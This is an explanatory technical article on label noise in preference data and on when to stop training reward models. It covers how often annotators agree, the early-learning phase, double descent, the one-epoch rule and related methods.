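# When to stop training reward models and preference models on noisy labels

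## Preference labels, annotator noise and the decision to stop

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. Developers use it in place of human judges because training a chat assistant takes far more judgments than people could supply. The reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the response that a human annotator preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, trains the language model directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model.

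Annotators get some labels wrong, and a large network that trains for long enough can learn to reproduce their mistakes. Networks tend to fit the pattern that most labels share before they fit individual wrong labels (the early-learning phase), so stopping at the right moment might produce a model that has learned the pattern and few of the mistakes. That moment is hard to recognize because the developer usually has no correct labels to check the model against.

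### From a comparison to a loss

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. Before seeing the post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. The labeler then rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Most pairs went to a single labeler because the team wanted as many labels as possible. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same general method for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, but had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time, so a ranking of nine yielded 36 pairs.

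Both teams then took a language model and replaced its last layer with one that outputs a score, r. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. A margin of zero means even odds. The loss on a pair is −log σ(margin), which is small when the model gives the recorded choice a high probability.

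*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues, 2022) introduced HH-RLHF, a public dataset of dialogue comparisons. In one pair, a user asks whether the assistant approves of littering. The chosen response recommends a bin, and the rejected one claims not to care. If a half-trained model scores them 1.2 and 0.4, the margin is 0.8, the probability of the recorded choice is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had clicked the wrong side, the margin would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

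The size of the gradient with respect to the margin is one minus the probability the model gives the recorded choice, so the correct label gives 0.31 here and the reversed label 0.69. When the margin reaches 3, the reversed label's gradient is twenty times the correct label's. Wrong labels therefore have more influence on the updates as the model improves. The loss on a pair approaches zero without reaching it, so the optimizer can always lower the training loss a little further.

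### What a stopping criterion consists of

An epoch is one pass through the training pairs. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and measure each on a held-out set of pairs not used for training. The table illustrates a typical worry with an invented training curve. The curve is for a dataset in which one label in five is the reverse of the clean label, meaning the label the annotation was meant to record.

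| Epochs completed | Training loss | Agreement with recorded labels, training pairs | Accuracy on clean labels, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 63% | 71% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 66% | 74% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 79% | 72% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 91% | 68% |
| 4 | 0.11 | 97% | 65% |

A model that predicted every clean label correctly would agree with only 80% of the recorded labels. A model can therefore reach the 97% in the last row only by memorizing, which means fitting the labels of particular examples through features that don't generalize to unseen ones. The training loss falls throughout, so it can't be used to detect the peak after one epoch.

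A stopping criterion has two parts, a measured signal and a rule that uses it to pick a checkpoint. Anyone who could see the last column would use it as the signal. The rule might be to stop after two worsening measurements in a row and return to the best checkpoint, which in the table means stopping after epoch 3 and keeping the model from epoch 1. The number of worsening measurements tolerated is called the patience. Some patience is necessary because measurements vary by chance. With 500 held-out pairs, an accuracy of 74% has a standard error of about two percentage points, as large as the drop between epochs 1 and 2. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small network on top of a frozen language model for up to 600 epochs, with a patience of 30.

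In practice, the last column is missing. The obvious substitute is noisy held-out accuracy, which is the model's agreement with the recorded labels on held-out pairs labeled by the same fallible annotators. Other signals come from the training pairs.

A rising held-out loss is weak evidence that a model has begun to memorize wrong labels, because overfitting does not require them. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on the tenth of HH-RLHF with the most clear-cut preferences, where wrong labels ought to be rarest. Training loss dropped quickly toward zero while held-out loss rose, which they attributed to superficial patterns in the text.

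### Kinds of annotator noise

The simplest assumption about wrong labels is that each is an accident, equally likely on every pair. Its probability is the flip rate, η. Uniform flips are popular in experiments because they are easy to inject. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, reversed HH-RLHF training labels at random with probability 20% and then 40%, and the accuracy of a standard reward model on pairs from the same dataset went from 68.05% to 66.47% and then 59.99%. (The labels were not clean to begin with, so the real flip rates were somewhat higher.)

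Annotators presumably make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality than when one is obviously better. The noise then depends on the pair, and Pan and colleagues write its probability as ρ(x), a function of the example x. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treat a large reward model's scores as the truth and simulate such noise in two ways. One simulated annotator picks the better response with probability σ(Δ/γ), where Δ is the gap in true score and γ is a temperature, so it seldom mislabels pairs with large gaps and labels pairs with tiny gaps nearly at random. Another adds Gaussian error to both scores and picks the response with the higher result.

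Systematic error is noise that one can predict from the content of the pair. If annotators overrate length, for example, their mistakes all favor the longer answer. Zheng, Chiang, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested for this bias in AI judges, which are language models that label pairs in place of people. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list and had GPT-4 pad each list with a reworded copy of itself. GPT-4 favored the padded answers much less often than the other judges did. Most judges also favored whichever answer came first. A reward model can learn the length bias from the text, but not the position bias, because it scores each response without knowing the order in which the judge read them. If that order was random, position bias affects the reward model much like random label flips.

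Uniform label flips share no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorizing them, and stopping early may prevent that. But annotators' bias toward long answers is as consistent as any real preference, so the network will probably learn it early. In that case, no checkpoint will have learned the real preference without the bias.

Gao and colleagues trained a language model of 770 million parameters with DPO on labels from simulated annotators, and found that the annotators caused about equal harm at equal noise rates. None of the annotators' errors were tied to a feature of the text, so the result does not extend to systematic error.

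### How often annotators agree

Real datasets don't come with clean labels, so researchers have two people judge the same pair and count how often they pick the same response. The table gives these agreement rates for the projects already named and for *Safe RLHF* (2023), which describes a training method that asks crowdworkers about helpfulness and safety separately. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement, or 33% where ties count as a third answer.

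| Source | Who judged what | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labelers, summaries | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers, summaries | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labelers, responses to instructions | 72.6% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and crowdworker, dialogue | about 63% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Two labelers, chatbot answers, ties left out | 81% |
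| Zheng and colleagues | The same, ties counted | 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Two crowdworkers, one overall preference | 61.65% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Two crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69.00% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Two crowdworkers, safety only | 66.53% |

Supervision probably explains part of the spread. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers, monitored agreement and dismissed the weakest labelers. Bai and colleagues chose crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations and did not filter on agreement. Difficulty matters too. The researchers on the summarization project agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing among four texts, where random guessing would produce 25% agreement.

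People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response 68.0% of the time. This fell to 58.6% for comparisons where they had first called one response only slightly better. The sample is tiny, but differences in taste between people cannot explain this inconsistency.

These percentages measure agreement, not accuracy. Suppose each comparison has a correct label, and two annotators independently get it wrong with probability η. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − η)² + η². Agreement of 72% then implies a flip rate η of about 17%, and 63% implies about 25%. The calculation doesn't hold if annotators make the same errors for the same reason. For example, two annotators who are both swayed by length can agree on the wrong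 label.

### Where "20 to 40 percent" comes from

Papers on noisy preferences often repeat the claim that 20 to 40% of preference labels are wrong. Zhang, Jing and colleagues write that noise corrupts 20–40% of open-source preference data, citing Gao and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues, among others. Gao and colleagues give the range in their abstract and support it with a table of published noise rates. Only one entry in that table, 19–37%, is for human annotators, and it is credited to Zheng and colleagues. The other entries are for AI judges and reward models.

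Zheng and colleagues, however, measured how often people agreed, which was 81% without ties and 63% with them. That leaves disagreement rates of 19% and 37%, which exactly match the ends of the human range in Gao and colleagues' paper. Gao and colleagues do not show this calculation, but their human range seems to be a disagreement rate relabeled as an error rate. Its upper end includes cases in which one person called a tie and the other did not. Gao and colleagues also describe the labelers as crowd workers, but they were mostly graduate students, whom the original study counts as experts. Under the independence formula, 19% disagreement would mean that about 11% of labels are wrong.

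Estimates of error itself vary even more widely. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, shuffling the order of the data, and averaged their margins for each pair. For about 25% of pairs the average was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the other response higher even though they had trained on the label. On held-out data, GPT-4 agreed with the human label in only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average margin, and in 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. Many of those low-margin labels do look like mistakes. But models trained on the same data learn the same biases, so this method would miss a systematic error and could flag a sincere minority opinion.

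Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions, and estimated 38.97% for the same dataset. Their other estimates range from 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, to 47.77% for SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Predictions from a classifier that had learned nothing would differ from about half the labels in a balanced dataset, so the SHP figure may reflect how hard the labels are to predict more than how many are wrong.

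### Disagreement without error

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes in two datasets. In MultiPref, where four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs, annotators had opposed preferences on about 39% of pairs, leaving out those where everyone's preference was slight or a tie. In HelpSteer2 the share was 24%. They then looked for causes in samples of the disagreements, allowing more than one per pair. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an underspecified prompt to 20% and 22%. Hallucinations and other faults in the responses, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%.

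One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and it is hard to see which annotator made a mistake. The classification is itself a judgment. The three authors who did it had an agreement score of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Some disagreement disappears when people discuss it. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project reached about 95% agreement on comparisons they had discussed, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) reports that agreement rose from 63% to about 85%. Discussion can bring up a fact that someone missed or wear down a minority, and the agreement rates do not distinguish the two. The *Safe RLHF* figures suggest that disagreement also comes from having to trade helpfulness against safety in a single answer, since crowdworkers agreed more when they did not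 have to.

Where annotators want different things, a single clean label may not exist. Suppose 70 out of 100 prefer response A. If A is correct and the other 30 made a mistake, any positive margin for A is acceptable. If people are divided, the model should learn the probability 0.7, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry margin of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. When a model trains only on the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows past that value, so the loss gives no reason to stop there. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry reward models separated the responses in divided pairs about as decisively as in pairs on which annotators agreed, even after training on every individual vote.

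This changes when training should stop. Suppose later epochs move the model's probability for A from 0.70 to 0.95. Accuracy against the majority label stays the same, but the average log loss over the hundred votes rises from 0.61 to 0.93. A developer who selects checkpoints by log loss would keep the earlier one, while accuracy would show no harm from the extra training. The right metric depends on how the reward model will be used. Picking the best of several candidate responses requires only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning uses the score itself as the reward, so an inflated margin affects the language model's training.

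Most preference pairs have only one label, so we don't know how a larger group of annotators would have split, and an unusual label could be a mistake or an honest minority view. If it was a mistake, a checkpoint that never fitted it is the better model, but if it was an honest view, stopping early resolves the disagreement in the majority's favor without making that choice explicit.

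## Why networks fit consistent labels before wrong ones

Evidence for the early-learning phase came from experiments on how much a network can memorize. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. An image classifier with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it scored 9.78% on test images, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of random labels without its settings being retuned for the task.

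With random labels, the training loss took longer to start falling, because at first nothing the network learned from one image helped with another. Once the loss started to fall, it fell quickly. When only some of the labels were random, the networks again fitted all the labels, but took longer as the share of random ones increased.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a small network for one epoch from 100 random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each example. With real data, it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, while the examples differed much less with random data. Real images evidently contain patterns that a network picks up reliably within one epoch.

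They then replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. Validation accuracy peaked while accuracy on the training labels was still low, then fell as the network fit the noise. Over the same period, the boundaries between predicted classes became more intricate, so more validation images could be slightly altered in a way that changed the network's prediction.

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the classifier predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled images. Later it switched to predicting their wrong labels.

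### A hundred pairs that share one feature

A small example shows why this happens. Suppose we have 100 preference pairs, each with one response that answers the user's question and one that dodges it. The clean label always favors the answer, but annotators mislabeled 30 of the pairs. Let p be the model's probability that the answer is preferred, and suppose for now that the model's only input is which response answers the question.

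As before, the pull of each pair is its residual, which is one minus the probability the model assigns to the recorded choice. If p is the probability the model assigns to the correct choice, the residual is 1 − p for a correct label and p for a flipped one.

| p | Pull from 70 correct labels | Pull from 30 flipped labels | Net pull toward the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 28 | 18 | 10 |
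| 0.7 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 24 | −10 |

At the start of training, every residual is 0.5, so the 70 correct labels outweigh the 30 wrong ones. The net gradient shrinks as p, the model's probability for the correct label, rises. It reaches zero at p = 0.7, where 70 × 0.3 equals 30 × 0.7.

Now suppose each pair also has a feature of its own, such as an odd phrase that no other pair contains. The weight on that feature gets its gradient from only one pair, so the gradient starts at a size of 0.5. The gradient for the shared feature's weight starts at 20, forty times as large, so the first updates mostly change that weight. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, gives the same explanation for real networks, that gradients from noisy examples partly cancel while those from a shared pattern add up. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021)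 reports a related result, that networks with several layers but no nonlinearities learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and memorize noise late.

When p reaches 0.7, the average training loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.61, and only features unique to individual pairs can lower it further. The flipped pairs now have residuals of 0.7, compared with 0.3 for the correct ones, so the weights on their unique features grow more than twice as fast. The flipped pairs also account for 59% of the remaining loss, though they are only 30% of the data.

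Memorizing flipped pairs does harm when the odd phrases the model uses to memorize them also appear in other responses, as they usually do. The weight the model learned for such a phrase then moves a new response's score in the wrong direction. If the phrases occurred nowhere else, their weights would never affect an unseen pair.

### The proof for two clusters

Liu and colleagues proved that training a linear model goes through these two stages. Their examples are points in d dimensions that form two clusters, one centered at a unit vector v and the other at −v. Points scatter around their center with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. A point's clean label is its cluster. With probability Δ, a fair coin toss replaces that label, so the flip rate is Δ/2.

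A linear classifier then trains by gradient descent on the usual classification loss. With n examples, its gradient is

(1/n) Σ xᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the point, yᵢ its recorded label (1 or 0) and pᵢ the predicted probability of label 1. The direction v plays the part of the shared feature. The private features come from the high dimension. The scatter is small in any one direction, but over d dimensions it adds up to a distance of about σ√d, much more than the gap between the centers, so each point has a large component that is all its own.

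The proof follows training up to T, the first step at which the classifier's weights have a component of at least 0.1 along v. The results hold with probability approaching 1 as n and d grow, provided σ is small enough. Until T, the descent direction has a correlation of at least 1/6 with v, whereas a random direction in so many dimensions would have almost none. The classifier assigns about half of the mislabeled points to their true cluster at the start and more than 99.99% of them at T. Meanwhile, the residuals shrink on correctly labeled points and grow on mislabeled ones, as in the table above.

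If d/n is greater than 1 − Δ/2, the classifier eventually fits every recorded label, including the wrong ones. Above that ratio, a flat boundary almost certainly exists that separates the points by their recorded labels, and gradient descent on this loss is known to find such a boundary when there is one. With a flip rate of 20%, d must exceed 80% of n.

If a developer freezes the language model and trains only the last layer, the reward margin is a linear function of the difference between the two responses' features, and the Bradley-Terry loss is the same as the loss in the theorem. But with 4,096 features and 100,000 pairs, d/n is about 0.04, far below 0.8. A reward model that memorizes a large set of flipped pairs must therefore do so by changing the language model's weights, a case the theorem does not cover.

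The proof also assumes a very clean pattern. Its constants require σ to be below about 0.005, which puts the cluster centers about 400 standard deviations apart along v. No feature of a written answer predicts human preference that well. The theorem shows that a good time to stop, T, exists in this model, but T is defined by the classifier's alignment with the true direction, which nobody can measure without knowing that direction.

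### Changing the loss instead of stopping

Liu and colleagues drew a different practical lesson. If training goes wrong because the correct labels lose their pull, one could restore the pull and keep training. Their method, early-learning regularization, keeps a running average of the model's past predictions for each training example:

t ← βt + (1 − β)p

Here p and t are lists of probabilities, one for each class, and β sets how slowly the average moves. The method adds λ log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩) to the loss on each example, where ⟨p, t⟩ measures how well the current prediction matches the average. This term gets lower as the match gets closer and more confident, so training favors keeping the earlier prediction, which was probably correct if the example is mislabeled.

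For the hundred pairs, suppose t has caught up with the current prediction, p = 0.7, and λ is 1. The gradient formula then adds 0.2 toward the correct answer on every pair, which raises the pull of a correct label from 0.3 to 0.5 and lowers that of a flipped label from 0.7 to 0.5. The net pull is 35 − 15 = 20, the same as at the start of training, and it stays at 20 as p increases.

On CIFAR-10, the method raised test accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2% with 40% label noise, and from 53.8% to 73.9% with 80% noise. The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, where accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.9%. That dataset has a million pictures from shopping websites, with naturally occurring errors in an estimated 38.5% of the labels. The method still needs held-out labels, because the team used separate validation sets to choose its settings.

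In preference data, the 30 dissenting labels may be honest minority views. If so, 0.7 is the right probability, and ordinary training stops changing the weight on the shared feature once the model predicts 0.7, but early-learning regularization would push the prediction further toward certainty.

### Language models that learned wrong sums

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also fit consistent labels before wrong ones. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct one, so the network could not get it by adding. For example, 3012 + 2473 was labeled 7143 instead of 5485.

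The team scored the first digit of each answer. On the mislabeled sums, the network initially learned to give the correct digit, and by step 4,000 it did so nearly 100% of the time, although it had never seen the correct answers to those sums. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong labels. Du and colleagues call these the generalization stage and the memorization stage. They found a similar sequence in a second task, which required combining two facts, as in "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" In the generalization stage, accuracy on the corrected labels closely matched accuracy on unseen problems.

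Stopping early, at step 5,000, would have gained almost nothing in this experiment, because the network still solved unseen sums almost perfectly at the end of training, even though it had memorized the wrong answers. Halfway through the trained network's layers, the team could read off the correct digit for about 50% of the mislabeled sums and the memorized digit for about 10%. One layer later, they could read off the correct digit for roughly 0% and the memorized digit for roughly 100%. The network apparently still did the addition, then replaced the result with the memorized answer in its later layers.

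Memorization is probably more harmful with preference data than with addition, where the rule is exact and only one label in twenty was wrong. Du and colleagues expect generalization to collapse at higher noise rates, and they warn that it does not always come before memorization.

### When wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the reverse order for addition modulo 113, in which the sum starts again from zero whenever it reaches 113. They gave a share of the training problems a random wrong answer and trained two-layer networks on full batches, using the entire training set for each update. Accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones. The gap was not large, but it appeared with every optimizer they tried and was wider when fewer labels were wrong.

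Their explanation starts from the gradient, which they split into a part from the correct labels, g_c, and a part from the noisy labels, g_n. A small update lowers the loss per example at rates proportional to

s_c = g_c · (g_c + g_n) / N_c  and  s_n = g_n · (g_c + g_n) / N_n

where N_c and N_n are the numbers of correct and noisy examples. At the start of training, the two parts pointed in partly opposite directions, but both rates were positive and s_n was the larger. Each wrong label got more out of an update than each correct one.

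In the example with a hundred pairs, the shared feature gives s_c = 35 × 20 / 70 = 10 and s_n = −15 × 20 / 30 = −10, so the loss on flipped pairs rises at first. A network can fit wrong labels first only if their gradient lies mostly along features where the correct labels don't oppose it. That is plausible for modular addition, because its rule is hard to find. Until a network has found the rule, the correct answers follow no pattern it can use, so it has no reason to fit them before the wrong ones. Liu and Lu's networks fitted all the training data early on, but their accuracy on unseen problems improved only much later, a delay known as grokking.

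Liu and Lu also expect the effect to weaken or vanish with small batches, because each update then contains different wrong labels, and a step that helps to memorize one batch does little for the next. If they are right, the effect should be less of a problem for reward models, which developers normally train on small batches. But full batches cannot fully explain the effect, because the theorem of Liu and colleagues also concerns full-batch gradient descent, and there the network learns the correct pattern first.

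Liu and Lu report the same reversal on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 5% of labels corrupted. Accuracy after one epoch was 10.87% on the noisy labels and 2.86% on the clean ones. After two epochs it was 6.47% and 46.29%. In full-batch training an epoch is a single update, so accuracy was higher on the noisy labels for only one step. That difference may be due to chance, because a network that gets 2.86% of digits right gets the other 97.14% wrong. If the corrupted labels are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, its mistakes will match about 97.14 / 9 = 10.8% of them by accident. The same calculation predicts about 6% after the second epoch. The MNIST figures are therefore roughly what one would expect from a network that had memorized no wrong labels, so the case for noise-first learning depends on the arithmetic task.

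### Test error that falls twice

The late improvement in modular addition raises a problem for any stopping criterion, because test error can fall, rise and then fall again within one training run. This pattern is called epoch-wise double descent, and Nakkiran and colleagues first reported it for deep networks in 2019. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels for up to 4,000 epochs. Only the networks wide enough to fit all the training labels showed double descent. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reports that more noise makes the rise in the middle more pronounced.

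A stopping rule with a small patience would stop during the rise and return to the first minimum, which is a mistake if the second minimum is lower. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, analyzed this pattern in a linear model where some features are quick to learn but noisy and others are slow to learn but clean. Test error falls while the model learns the quick features, rises as it fits the noise in them, and falls again as it learns the slow features.

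The best time to stop depends on how much label noise there is. With very little, error keeps falling, so there is no reason to stop early. With a moderate amount, error falls, rises, and then falls to a lower second minimum, so a patience rule that stops during the rise picks the wrong checkpoint. With a lot of noise, error falls again after the rise but stays above the first minimum, so the first minimum is the best checkpoint.

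Stephenson and Lee then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 0% to 10% random labels, using ten random seeds per setting. In the larger networks, double descent appeared once noise exceeded about 2.5%. Toward the upper end of the range, the second minimum was no longer lower than the first, so early stopping failed only in a band of fairly low noise.

There is no strong reason to expect this band to apply to preference data. It comes from ten-class image recognition, and networks in Liu and Lu's arithmetic task improved late in training under much heavier noise. If the band did apply, Pan and colleagues' estimates of label error would put HH-RLHF well above it and PKU-SafeRLHF below it.

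The second descent also depends on how the network is trained. Stephenson and Lee removed it by taking the slow features out of the input, which made the final model worse. They also removed it by changing the training dynamics, which left the final model as good as before or better. This suggests that a checkpoint chosen under one training setup may be the wrong one under another. A developer who sees held-out accuracy fall can't tell from the curve so far whether it will recover. The only direct check is to continue at least one run well past the first peak.

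### Conditions for the phase

The correct labels must be in the majority within each pattern, as Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out for image classes in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*. The size of the majority also matters. With 45 of the hundred pairs flipped, the initial net pull would be 5 instead of 20, and the shared feature would have a much smaller head start over the private ones.

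Having mostly correct labels overall does not protect against a shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers. If annotators chose the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs where it was the worse one, the net pull on length starts at 10 in the wrong direction. This problem is worse for reward models trained on a weaker model's labels.

Bai, Yang and colleagues compared several kinds of label noise on CIFAR-10, using networks they stopped early. The table gives each network's test accuracy. It also gives the share of correct labels among the training examples where the network's prediction matched the recorded label. A high share means the network had fitted few wrong labels.

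| Noise | Test accuracy | Correct labels among those the network agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all classes | 82.6% | 98.8% |
| 20%, dependent on the image | 84.4% | 98.7% |
| 40%, dependent on the image | 74.7% | 90.8% |
| 50%, spread over all classes | 70.8% | 94.7% |
| 45%, always to the neighboring class | 60.6% | 72.5% |

Errors that always turned one class into the same other class did by far the most damage, partly because the correct label had only a narrow majority. 55% of a class's images kept the correct label, and 45% shared a single wrong one. When wrong labels are spread over nine classes, each gets only about 6%. Preference labels can't be spread out this way, because a pair has just one wrong answer and all the errors go there. Errors that depended on the image did no more harm at 20% than random errors. Noise that varies with content seems tolerable as long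 as the mistakes don't all go in the same direction.

Training settings affect how long a network fits consistent labels before it memorizes wrong ones. In the linear model, T grows at least in inverse proportion to the learning rate, so a lower learning rate allows more steps before memorization begins. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, was the best of the methods they compared at slowing the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

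One stopping point may not suit the whole network. Bai, Yang and colleagues tested individual layers by freezing the network up to each one and retraining the rest on clean labels. Layers near the output reached their best state after fewer epochs than layers near the input, and deteriorated more afterwards. Training the later layers for fewer epochs than the early ones raised test accuracy under 50% noise from 70.8% to 75.9%. A reward model starts as a pretrained language model with an untrained output layer, so the best stopping points for its layers may well differ even more.

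## The one-epoch rule for reward models

Most developers of reward models decide in advance to train for one epoch rather than search for the best stopping point. Memorizing a label cannot lower the measured loss until the second epoch, because each pair appears only once per epoch. A model can still learn consistent mistakes in the labels during the first epoch. This risk matters most when a weaker model supplied the labels.

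### Where the rule comes from

The usual reference for the one-epoch rule is the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The team trained its reward model for one epoch on rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. They report in an appendix that further epochs quickly overfitted the model and made the validation loss clearly worse, but they published no curve. They split customers' prompts by organization, so the validation loss measured how well the model handled requests from customers it had never seen, which is a fairly demanding test.

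*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists the reward models behind Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant and Meta's Llama 2 among those trained for one epoch. Anthropic's published learning curves end after that epoch. Meta says it stopped there because it had seen overfitting in earlier experiments, but its report doesn't plot them. So none of the three best-known sources for the rule shows what happened in a second epoch.

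*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends training for only one epoch, arguing that reward models overfit extremely fast. It adds that validation accuracy above 75% often means the model has overfitted to annotation artifacts. Memorizing training labels can't explain high accuracy on unseen pairs, so if the guide is right, the model must be learning systematic errors shared by the training and validation labels. Stopping after one epoch would not prevent the model from learning those errors.

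### Cohere's collapse on the second epoch

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), which describes a language model with 111 billion parameters, reports the most severe damage. Cohere found that its reward models memorized heavily and that their performance collapsed on a second epoch over the same data. It did not publish a curve of the collapse or specify how it measured performance.

Cohere responded by training in two stages on different data. The first stage runs for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality pairs that an ensemble of reward models relabeled. The second uses about 350,000 high-quality pairs and a peak learning rate about a thirteenth as high. Some of its labels reflect how strongly people preferred a response, and others come from ensembles of models. Cohere moved a pair to the first stage if an ensemble's label contradicted the human annotation.

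Both stages use soft labels, which are probabilities instead of a choice of one response. In the second stage, a gold-standard pair gets the label 0.999 and a gold-standard tie gets 0.5. The loss on a soft label is lowest when the model predicts that probability, so the reward margin has a finite target. The target is ln(0.999/0.001), or about 6.9, for a label of 0.999, and zero for a tie.

Putting the most reliable labels last makes sense given the early-learning phase, because memorization is most likely late in training. But Cohere doesn't compare this order with a single mixed stage, so it is unclear how much the order contributed.

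### What one gradient step does

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, offer a theoretical reason why short training works. They replace the neural network with a table that holds one score for each option, where an option stands for a possible response. All scores start equal. After one gradient step on the whole dataset, the scores of any two options a and b differ by

r(a) − r(b) = α [(wins of a − losses of a) − (wins of b − losses of b)]

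where α is the step size, with constant factors absorbed into it. As in the example of the hundred pairs, every residual starts at 0.5, so each win raises an option's score by the same amount and each loss lowers it by that amount.

Full maximum likelihood (training until the loss can fall no further) gives very different scores. The table shows the scores from both methods for options that were each compared with only one other option.

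| Record | Score after one step, in units of α | Margin over the opponent at maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Won 1 of 1 | 1 | Grows without limit |
| Won 15 of 15 | 15 | Grows without limit |
| Won 60 of 100 | 20 | 0.41 |
| Won 40 of 100 | −20 | −0.41 |
| Lost 1 of 1 | −1 | Falls without limit |

One training step scores an option with 60 wins and 40 losses far above an option that won its only comparison, but maximum likelihood reverses that order. The 40 losses limit the first option's margin to ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The undefeated option's margin has no limit, because the loss on its single win keeps shrinking as the margin grows.

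A single noisy comparison can therefore put the wrong option first. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the best option has a true score of 1 and two others have 0. The dataset compares the best option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third option wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, maximum likelihood ranks it above the best option by an infinite margin, and a language model trained to maximize the score would choose it every time.

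A weakness of the one-step score is that it measures the amount of evidence as well as the quality of the option. An option that wins all 15 of its comparisons ranks below one that wins 60 of 100, although the undefeated option is probably better. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can be far from their true values after one step.

An epoch also takes many steps, about 1,560 with 100,000 pairs and batches of 64. Most responses in a preference dataset appear in only a few comparisons, so counting each response's wins would reveal little. Applied to features instead of responses, the result describes the head start that the shared feature had in the hundred pairs. That is a reason to prefer an early checkpoint, but not specifically the one at the end of the first epoch.

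### Softening the labels after each epoch

The method that Zhu and colleagues propose allows training to continue but changes the labels as it goes. After each epoch, every label y moves toward p, the model's current probability for the recorded choice:

y ← (1 − β)y + βp

In the language-model experiments, β was 0.7. Suppose that after one epoch the model gives a correctly labeled choice a probability of 0.7 and a flipped one 0.3. Their labels, which both started at 1, become 0.79 and 0.51, so the flipped label now indicates almost no preference.

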